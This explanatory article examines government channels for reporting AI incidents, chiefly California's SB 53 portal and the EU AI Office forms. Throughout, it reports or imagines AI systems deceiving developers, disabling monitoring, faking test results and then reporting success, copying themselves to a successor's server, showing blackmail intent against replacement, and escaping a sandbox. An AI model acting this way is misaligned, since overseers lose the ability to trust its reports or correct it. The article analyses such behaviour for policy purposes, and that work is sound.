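# Government portals for reporting AI safety incidents and developer wrongdoing

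## What a government reporting channel is and what it might catch

Government reporting channels for artificial intelligence (AI) are official forms, inboxes and hotlines for telling a public authority that an AI system has done something dangerous or that the company behind it has broken the law. Two of the best known are in California and the European Union. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal under the state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office runs several forms under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Some channels take reports from companies, others from employees, and a few from anybody.

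The case for such channels starts from the fact that AI companies hold the training records, internal test results and logs of what their models do, and largely choose how much to publish. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, observe that most of the information in circulation about a developer's practices is what the developer deliberately disclosed, whether or not the law required it. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on public disclosure. The average scores were 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for what happens once people use the models. The scores are two years old, and they measure only disclosure. A company with a low score may still test its models carefully without publishing the results, and outsiders can't tell whether it does.

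News coverage fills in some of the rest. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that anyone can contribute to, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that because the catalogue depends on the press, it misses minor events and gives too much weight to famous ones. They found a mean reporting delay of 170 days among its self-driving car incidents. They could compare those entries with a better record only because California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to file collision reports. Chatbots and coding agents have no public record of that kind. Journalists are also probably less likely to learn of a model misleading its own engineers on a company's servers than of a car crash in the street.

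### Four kinds of submission

The messages that reach an authority fall into four kinds, which differ in who sends them and what they allege.

A developer must file a mandatory incident report with the authority, before a deadline, when it discovers that its own model was involved in an event listed in the law. In California, frontier developers have 15 days to report. These are developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In the report, the company says that an event occurred but need not admit that anyone was at fault.

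A voluntary incident report describes the same sort of event, but the sender is a member of the public with no duty to report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs the public and developers to one portal, but the office must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. People tend to complain to companies rather than to government, which makes voluntary reports less likely. In a European Commission poll cited in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Still, companies' own monitoring misses some incidents that other people could report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*,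 cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have been company staff, so the figure is better evidence of the limits of automated monitoring than of what the public can see.

A whistleblower's tip comes from someone who learned of an organisation's wrongdoing through a work relationship with it. The tip might allege that the organisation hid a test result or released a model without the checks it had promised. Because the sender may lose a job over it, the law usually forbids retaliation. Who qualifies varies. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use the AI Office's form. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk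 of critical safety incidents (the four kinds of event that the law makes reportable), and leaves other staff to the state's general whistleblower law. As Bommasani and colleagues note, many existing protections centre on violations of law, and a company that ignores its own safety policy when it releases a model may not have broken any law.

A complaint alleges that somebody has broken a particular law, and the sender doesn't need to be an insider. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations may all use the AI Office's complaint form. Complainants must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page, whereas the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets insiders withhold their names and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Firms that build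 products on another company's general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, have a separate form, the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*.

One set of facts can lead to all four. Suppose a developer's internal model switches off its monitoring software and hides this from the engineers. If the event meets the legal definition, the company has to report it. If the managers keep quiet, an engineer whose job covers such risks can tell California's Attorney General that the company has broken its reporting duty. A customer who notices similar behaviour in the public version can submit a voluntary report, and one who thinks the provider has neglected a duty under the AI Act can complain to the AI Office.

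Reporting systems also serve different purposes that conflict. Wei and Heim distinguish learning, where an authority collects reports so that others can avoid the same failure, from accountability, where it collects them to correct or punish. Few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine are slow to volunteer information. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by fining large developers, up to $1 million per violation, for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself. But an honest report might reveal that the company had departed from its published safety framework, for which it can be fined.

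### Harm, misbehaviour and the ground between

Acute harm here means death, injury, large property loss or serious disruption that can be tied to a particular event, such as a hospital patient's death from a wrong dose. Behavioural misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user, for example by deceiving them, evading oversight or cheating, whether or not harm follows. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test and then tells its user that the program works is misaligned, even if the user notices at once.

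Safety engineers have names for the steps between a safe system and a harmful event. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim put these in sequence and include a stage they call a "situation," in which a hazard meets the outside world.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent maintain its dosing software. The agent has permission to edit the tests that check its own work, which is a hazard. Once the hospital starts prescribing with the software, the hazard becomes a situation. The agent then fails to get a calculation right, deletes the test that would have exposed the error and reports success. If a pharmacist spots the absurd dose before it leaves the dispensary, the hospital has had a near miss. If the pharmacist overlooks it and a patient is injured, the hospital has had what Wei and Heim call a harm event.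 A rule that makes only harm reportable would not cover the near miss, though it reveals as much about the agent, which did the same thing in both cases.

Misalignment and harm can therefore each occur without the other. Wei and Heim cite, among the cases that justify incident reporting, a demonstration that general-purpose AI is capable of blackmail and deception. Such a demonstration need not injure anybody, but it is evidence of what the same model might do with real access to people and money.

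The same list includes AI systems that helped to plan explosives attacks and to carry out a $25.6 million financial scam. Such harms can occur even when a model does what its user and developer intend. A poisoner could kill someone using the answers to a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions, each of which any developer would want the model to answer for a student. California's SB 53 covers harm from both obedient and disobedient models in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The listed routes to such an incident include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which an obedient model could give, and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

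Some events are hard to classify. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The company lost property, but whether the system misbehaved or just made a mistake depends on details such as whether it had instructions to leave the code alone.

Safety reporting is about protecting people from an AI system, and security reporting is about protecting the system from people. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. Security reports normally assume that the system's operator is the victim of an attacker. That assumption holds when thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and such a theft involves no misalignment. It doesn't hold well when a model breaks into someone else's computers, because the attacker is then the developer's own product.

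### What counts as an "incident"

Most policy definitions of an AI incident require harm that has already happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out a scale that rises from hazards through incidents to disasters. A companion explainer, *Name it to tame it*, links incidents to actual harm and hazards to potential harm. An incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human or other legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Under these definitions, the hospital's near miss is a hazard.

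The AI Act's term, "serious incident", also depends on a list of harms that have occurred. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it excludes near misses. The term is broader than acute harm in one respect, because it includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Software that unlawfully screened out disabled job applicants could qualify without injuring anyone.

Public catalogues tend to be broader. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, and AIAAIC also includes events that could cause harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Four accepted only vulnerabilities, the security term for weaknesses that may lead to an incident, while the AI Incident Database took hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents of every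 kind.

SB 53 mixes the two approaches. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or other harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, and requires only a material increase in catastrophic risk. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

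Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to begin with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it later, because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected so much that useful reports were lost. A broad test such as "could have caused harm" is also difficult to apply, because almost any false statement by a chatbot could conceivably lead to an injury.

The argument for a broad definition of a reportable incident is that serious harm is too rare to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that nuclear regulators make some precursor events reportable even when nobody came close to harm. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Wei and Heim claim only that near misses may be similarly valuable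 if they are about as common in AI as in healthcare or other industries, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording them. The definition matters more for misalignment than for accidents in general, because a model that deceives and is caught in time will usually have harmed no one.

### Where California's channel came from

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report, published in June 2025, recommended that government collect reports of "adverse events", a term from medicine. It noted that such regimes usually require companies to report and allow the public to do so, and it favoured the same combination for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It took no position on any particular bill. The Legislature cited the report in SB 53 in September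 2025 and adopted the same split. By July 2025, Wei and Heim counted two jurisdictions that had already adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the EU.

### The main channels

| Authority | Who may use it | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, California | Frontier developers, who must report; members of the public, who may | Critical safety incidents; also large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models |
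| Attorney General, California | Covered employees of frontier developers | Specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 |
| European Commission, AI Office: whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the office supervises; anonymity allowed | Harmful practices and other violations of the AI Act |
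| European Commission, AI Office: complaint tool | Any person or organisation, under their own name | Alleged infringements of the AI Act that involve AI systems the office supervises |
| European Commission, AI Office: downstream providers' channel | Companies whose AI systems contain another provider's general-purpose model, under their own name | Complaints about the model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act |

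## California's reporting portal, step by step

Cal OES, which coordinates California's response to disasters, has been responsible for receiving AI incident reports since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules are in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. Cal OES gave the job to its cybersecurity unit, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes the bill's author as saying that companies would report to the Attorney General. The Assembly's amendments of 5 September 2025, a week before its final vote, sent the reports to Cal OES instead, so the first official to read a report works in emergency management or cybersecurity, not law enforcement. The center's own statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes its response team California's primary unit for detecting and responding to cyber threats.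 Its staff should know what to do with a report of stolen model weights. A report that a model had deceived its developer is further from their usual work, and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to employ anyone who studies how models behave.

### Filing a report

Cal OES's portal page has a link and a QR code that lead to the shared portal, where senders can submit reports confidentially. The page includes the full rule on summaries of risk from internal use, which only large developers need. It does not define a critical safety incident, so members of the public who are unsure whether an event qualifies have to follow a link to the bill to find the definition.

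The California Legislature set four things that an incident report must include:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The minimum list does not include the model's name, the developer's name, supporting evidence, or the sender's name and contact details. Most senders would identify the model in their statement, and Cal OES can ask for more than the minimum.

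The second item is much harder for an outsider than for a company with lawyers. A customer who catches a model hiding what it did would have to explain why the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, usually without seeing the model's logs or knowing what else it can do. An outsider may not be able to answer the fourth item. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own internal testing. Until then, Hugging Face could not have said whose model was responsible or whether its developer had released it.

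### Deadlines for developers

The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company whose monitoring misses an incident has no deadline to meet. SB 53 addresses this weakness only for large developers, which must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

An outsider may be able to trigger a company's duty to report an incident. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a way for people to contact it. If the company learned of a qualifying incident from a user's message, it would arguably have discovered the incident and would then have 15 days to tell the state. Someone who reports to Cal OES therefore has a reason to write to the company as well.

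If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be Cal OES. For example, if a developer learned that one of its models had escaped its control, injured a patient by altering a hospital's dosing software and was still at work in other hospitals, it would do better to call the police and the hospitals than to fill in a form. It is not entirely clear whether the company must then also report to Cal OES, because the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The more natural reading is that it must, since the event is still a critical safety incident.

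Fifteen days will often be too short for a full investigation. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to, so the state could be left with the company's first guess about what went wrong. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models below the frontier threshold.

Developers may eventually be able to comply without using the portal. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and failing to do so would violate SB 53. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might no longer hear about that developer's incidents directly. Cal OES has little to designate for now. In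 September 2026 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### How Cal OES handles the two kinds of sender

Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports and allows it to review the public's, but does not define that review or set a deadline for it. The section gives Cal OES no power to demand a company's logs or question its engineers, and does not require it to investigate a report or tell the sender what it concluded.

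There is no guarantee that anyone will read a public report. The section doesn't require Cal OES to acknowledge it, reply to it, investigate what it describes or explain a decision to set it aside. SB 53 entitles covered employees who raise concerns with a large developer to more of a response than members of the public get from the state. The developer must have an internal process for raising concerns anonymously and must update those employees every month on its investigation.

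There are practical reasons for the discretion, since anyone can use the portal and a small office that had to study every complaint about a rude chatbot would have less time for the reports that matter. But the bill's supporters, in a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, justified public reporting with the California Report's argument that combining it with mandatory developer reports "maximally grows the evidence base". Public reports can only add to that evidence if someone reads them. The bill could have required the office to acknowledge and categorize each report, which would have taken less work than a full review and left a record of what people were seeing.

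### Who else can see a report

The California Public Records Act ordinarily lets people request government documents, but incident reports from developers and the public are exempt, as are covered employees' reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The Legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The section does not stop members of the public from publishing their own reports elsewhere.

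Reporting an incident to the state is therefore not the same as disclosing it to the public. KQED pointed out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no equivalent rule requiring an AI developer to announce that its model has escaped its control.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The statute does not require them to share reports, although CalMatters, a California news organisation, wrote in December 2025 that reports closed to the public would be shared with legislators and the Governor. The section does not list foreign regulators, so it gives Cal OES no express permission to forward a report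 to the European AI Office. It also does not tell Cal OES to warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way, or the people affected by an incident.

### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The Attorney General must similarly summarise reports from covered employees.

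The annual Cal OES report covers only reviewed incidents, so it will leave out any public submission that nobody reviews. If 40 people reported that the same model had lied to them about its actions, and Cal OES chose not to review their messages, the annual report could omit them all. It could also omit events that Cal OES reviews but decides are not critical safety incidents, though these might include early signs of trouble. The statute doesn't forbid Cal OES from publishing a count of everything it receives, and such a count would reveal little about any company.

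Anonymizing the report will probably remove much of its detail. Few companies train frontier models, so readers might be able to guess the developer from even a brief description of an unusual event. The safest report for Cal OES would give only totals by type of incident, which would not help engineers at other companies prevent similar incidents.

Nobody outside government can yet judge the result. In August 2026, the State of California's register of mandatory reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed due dates from 2027 to 2038 and no filings. That month, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* included several papers on cybersecurity and earthquake warning but had no entry for SB 53.

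### Penalties

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, follow its safety framework, or publish or transmit a required document. The penalty also applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a member of the public who knows that a company failed to report an incident can't. Cal OES can't impose it either.

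Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. A large developer by definition has, with its affiliates, revenue of over $500 million a year, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest. A lawsuit might worry such a company more than the fine, because it would reveal in open court an event that the reporting system would have kept confidential.

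Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. CalMatters described SB 53 as targeting only companies with $500 million in revenue, which is true of the penalty but not of the duty to report. A start-up with investor funding but little revenue could train a model above the threshold, lose control of it and not face this penalty for failing to report it.

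### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. Internal use means a company's use of its own models, including those it has never released. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives Cal OES in writing.

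These summaries may contain information about misbehaviour that incident reports lack. A large developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. An honest assessment of that risk would have to consider what the company's models have done. Suppose a coding model that only the company's engineers use alters its own activity logs twice in one quarter. Nobody is hurt, and the managers decide that the risk of catastrophe has not materially increased, so they file no incident report. The episodes could still appear in the quarterly summary as evidence about oversight. So could deception that testers had deliberately provoked, which the definition of a critical safety incident excludes.

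But a company could comply while saying very little. SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain or require the company to describe individual events. The requirement covers only catastrophic risk, so a company might leave out a model that cheats on its tasks every day if it sees no path from the cheating to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The rule against misleading statements gives some protection against a false summary, but less against a vague one.

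The law also does less with these summaries than with incident reports. Cal OES has no express duty to review them. They are not among the documents it may pass to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, and the annual report does not cover them. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. According to the California Legislature analysis, late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements.

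Secrecy may make the summaries franker, since a company has less to lose by admitting a problem to a few officials than to its competitors and the press. But it may also keep what those officials learn from reaching anyone else. In July 2026 KQED wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often developers had kept quiet about models that went rogue. The summaries could give Cal OES part of the answer, if companies describe such events in them.

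### Staff, money and reports received

The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up and run both reporting mechanisms, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES as a whole would have 1,914 positions. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving the request open.

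Legislators had no estimate of the cost to Cal OES when they passed the bill, because the amendments that gave it the work came too late for the fiscal analysis. They did have an estimate for the Attorney General's Department of Justice, which was for eight staff whose tasks included reviewing critical incident reports. Although the reviewing had since moved to Cal OES, the budget still proposed eight positions for the department, at $2.2 million in the first year. The state has therefore asked for eight people to enforce SB 53 and handle employees' reports, and two to receive and read incident reports and risk summaries. Two people could probably manage a handful of developers' filings, but they would struggle if a widely publicised failure brought in thousands of messages from the public. Cal OES would then find it hard to resist using its option to leave public reports unread.

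Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters before the law took effect that its impact would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. He also said only three of 13 companies his group had recently studied regularly reported incidents, so most developers probably had to get used to reporting incidents as well as to the new form.

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received from developers or the public, or how it decides which public reports to review. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She also said that no frontier company had met the law's threshold for an incident report when the bill passed. If that is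 still the case, Cal OES could have received no incident reports without any company having broken the law.

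## What California's law counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report an event to Cal OES only if it fits one of four short clauses in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. The California Legislature made these events reportable:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury (the weights clause);
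- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (the mass-harm clause);
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury (the loss-of-control clause);
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased (the deception clause).

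As Sidhu and colleagues point out, an event that has not yet harmed anyone is reportable only if it falls under the deception clause.

### Stolen weights and lost control

Under the weights clause, a theft becomes a critical safety incident only when someone is hurt. If thieves copy a model in March and use it in June to attack a hospital, and a patient dies in the attack, the developer has nothing to report in March. It must report in June only if it discovers that the attackers used its model, which would be hard because the model is running on the thieves' computers.

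A model could also copy its own weights to an outside server, and most safety researchers would want to know immediately if one did. The weights clause would not require a report unless the copying led to an injury, though the deception clause might if the model had deceived its developer while copying them.

Under the loss-of-control clause, one person's bodily injury is enough harm, and it need not be serious. Financial loss doesn't count. If an agent that nobody could stop destroyed records worth $900 million, that clause would not apply, and the loss would be too small for the mass-harm clause.

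The Legislature did not define "loss of control". The Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis uses that heading to discuss both a boat-racing program that piled up points by driving in circles and models that tried to evade human oversight. This broad sense covers any system that pursues a goal in a way people did not intend, while a narrower sense covers only systems that people can no longer stop or correct.

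The hospital agent described earlier deletes a failing test and so lets a wrong dose reach a patient. The patient's injury is reportable in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, because the hospital could have switched the agent off at any time. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broad sense, but the developer first decides whether an incident is reportable and has reasons to prefer the narrow sense.

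### Catastrophic risk

Both the mass-harm clause and the deception clause depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

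- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The committee explained the weapons route by saying that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. The Legislature accordingly excluded the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excluded lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share value does not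 count as property damage, even if a hacked company loses $2 billion in market value.

The definition leaves out some large harms. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model, step by step, through an attack on hospital computers, and 60 patients die. The model gave no help with a listed weapon, people supervised it throughout, and it did not evade anyone's control. On the plainest reading, none of the four clauses makes the deaths reportable. A lawyer might argue that a gang's supervision is not "meaningful" oversight, since the statute doesn't specify whose oversight counts. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also excludes harm that accumulates, such as 60 suicides over a year after 60 separate conversations with a chatbot.

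It is less clear whether the mass-harm clause applies only when harm reaches the numerical threshold. If a terrorist used a model's help to make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds but killed only five, the catastrophic risk probably would not have materialised, because that risk is of more than 50 casualties. A court that took seriously the instruction to interpret the law liberally might decide otherwise.

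### How the bill narrowed in 2025

The bill's definition was broader in the summer of 2025. FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site, lists Assembly amendments to the bill on 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The table compares the law with the July text, as set out in the Assembly committee's analysis that month.

| Element | Text of 8 July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
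| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit them | The same, if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Floor for catastrophic risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
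| Extent of the event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Models covered | All foundation models of a covered developer | Only models above the computing threshold |

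The wording of the mass-harm clause didn't change, but its meaning did, because the definition of catastrophic risk changed. The lower casualty threshold is the only row in which the law became clearly broader. The Assembly privacy committee made that change. It considered the bill on 16 July and, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), approved it by 9 votes to 0 after adding requirements.

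In July, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also agreed to a fifth kind of incident, which is not in the law. A developer would have had to report the first time one of its models reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk set in its own safety protocol, even if no one had been harmed and the model had not misbehaved. For example, if a company's protocol listed the ability to help a novice make a pathogen as a threshold, the company would have had to tell the state when a model first had that ability.

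The bill returned to the committee in September because the Assembly had "substantially amended" it since July, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's new analysis listed the changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. One change limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, also attributes the injury condition for incidents involving model weights or loss of control to the final amendments. A heading in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* summarizes the effect as "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report".

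Supporters of a narrow definition usually argue that a broad one would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. That argument has some force against requiring reports of every property loss from a malfunctioning agent, but much less against requiring reports of stolen weights, because these thefts are probably rare and the July wording left little doubt about what qualified. A better argument might be that a theft report would describe weaknesses in a company's defences, and hackers might break into Cal OES to read it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this worry in September, but about the summaries of internal-use risk, which stayed in the law.

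In July the committee said the reporting mechanism was meant to let officials identify potential harms and mitigate them before they became catastrophes. It repeated this explanation in September, when only the deception clause could still trigger a report before any harm occurred.

No one is required to review the definition regularly. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover "critical safety incident". The department could still offer an opinion on that definition, and the Legislature could amend it at any time.

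### The conditions of the deception clause

An event has to meet five conditions to fall under the deception clause. The developer will usually hold the evidence for all five.

The model must use deceptive techniques, a term the Legislature left undefined. A false statement is presumably not enough, because models often make mistakes. Clear examples would be writing fake log entries or behaving well only when the model detects that someone is watching. To prove deception, an investigator would first compare what the model did, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed, with what it reported. The investigator would then need evidence that the false report was not a mistake. That evidence might come from the written reasoning that many models produce before acting, or from repeated trials in which the false reports appear only when the truth would get the model stopped. A business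 that runs an agent on its own computers may have records of the agent's actions, but an ordinary user has only the conversation.

The deception must also be directed against the frontier developer, meaning the company that trained the model. A model that misleads an engineer at that company has arguably deceived the developer, since companies act through their staff. If it misleads an engineer at a bank that bought access to it, it has deceived a customer, which does not meet this requirement. Account records would show whether the engineer was using the developer's account or a customer's. Outsiders will therefore seldom witness deception that meets the requirement. An important exception could arise when developers scan customers' conversations for misuse, because a model that disguised its answers to get them past the scanner would be deceiving its developer in a conversation the customer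 can see.

The developer is harder to identify when another company has modified the model. The trade groups asked legislators to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the law contains no such statement.

The third condition is that the model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Permissions, activity logs and automated monitors all seem to fit that description. A routine software test is a less clear case because it is meant to find bugs, not to restrain the model. The words "to subvert" suggest that a failed attempt counts, so catching the model in time would not by itself excuse the developer from reporting. The evidence would be changes to permissions, gaps in the logs and alerts from the monitors, but a model that succeeds may leave none. A cloud company that rents computers to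 the developer might have separate records, but SB 53 does not require it to check them.

Fourth, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is reasonable because researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a company that had to report every resulting deception might run fewer such tests. But these tests are also where deception is most likely to be discovered. The exclusion was already in the July text, so it was not a concession made in September.

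The wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". If a model tricks the monitoring system unprompted during a test of whether it can write software, the episode is not excluded. The test's written plan, which the developer or an outside evaluator would have, would normally show what the testers were trying to elicit. The distinction matters for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's internal testing.

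The committee's own examples show how much the clause omits. Its September analysis described four cases of models behaving deceptively or evading oversight:

- GPT-4 told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it was a visually impaired human, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots.
- A model that was due for replacement inserted its code into the computer intended for its successor.
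- Models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponents.
- A version of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

Probably none of these four incidents would have been reportable. The committee acknowledged that all of them happened in research settings. GPT-4 deceived a worker, not its developer, and the models playing chess attacked an opponent. The model that copied itself came closest to meeting the deception clause, but that happened in an experiment on scheming.

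Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition, which was absent in July, is the hardest to apply. The Legislature did not specify the baseline for this increase, which might be the developer's estimate before the episode, the risk from the company's previous model, or the risk if the model had not been deceptive.

On a broad reading, nearly any deception of this kind would qualify. Evading control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, and monitoring is one of the main safeguards against such evasion, so a model that deceives its monitors has made catastrophe more likely. The instruction to construe the law liberally supports this reading, as does a legislative finding that reports should inform authorities of "emerging risks to public safety".

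The bill's history supports a narrower reading. The July text already covered models that deceived their developers to subvert controls. Legislators then added the words about catastrophic risk, which would have almost no effect if every such deception satisfied them. On this reading, the developer must assess what the model could have done after subverting the controls. That depends on the model's skills at hacking or biology, its access to the internet, and whether other safeguards would have stopped it. The developer also has this evidence, in its capability tests and risk assessments.

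The narrower reading is probably the better one legally, and it gives developers a lot of discretion. A company that believes its model could not contribute to 50 deaths can choose not to report even flagrant deception by the model. A dishonest company could claim the same belief, and Cal OES would have no report to prompt questions. Employees who disagree can report to the Attorney General under a section of the Labor Code that defines these incidents slightly more broadly.

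### Five invented cases

The cases below are invented, and a court might interpret the law differently. No one steals or alters a model's weights in any of them, so the weights clause never applies.

| Case | Mass harm | Loss of control | Deception | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's flattery feeds a user's delusion, and he injures a neighbour | No | Probably not | No | The developer could still control the chatbot, which did not deceive it |
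| A model threatens an executive in a staged test | No | No | No | Nobody was hurt, and testers set out to provoke the behaviour |
| An agent fakes test results for a customer | No | No | No | The customer is not the developer |
| A model disables its developer's logging during ordinary work | No | No | Possibly | Whether it hid the change, and whether this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
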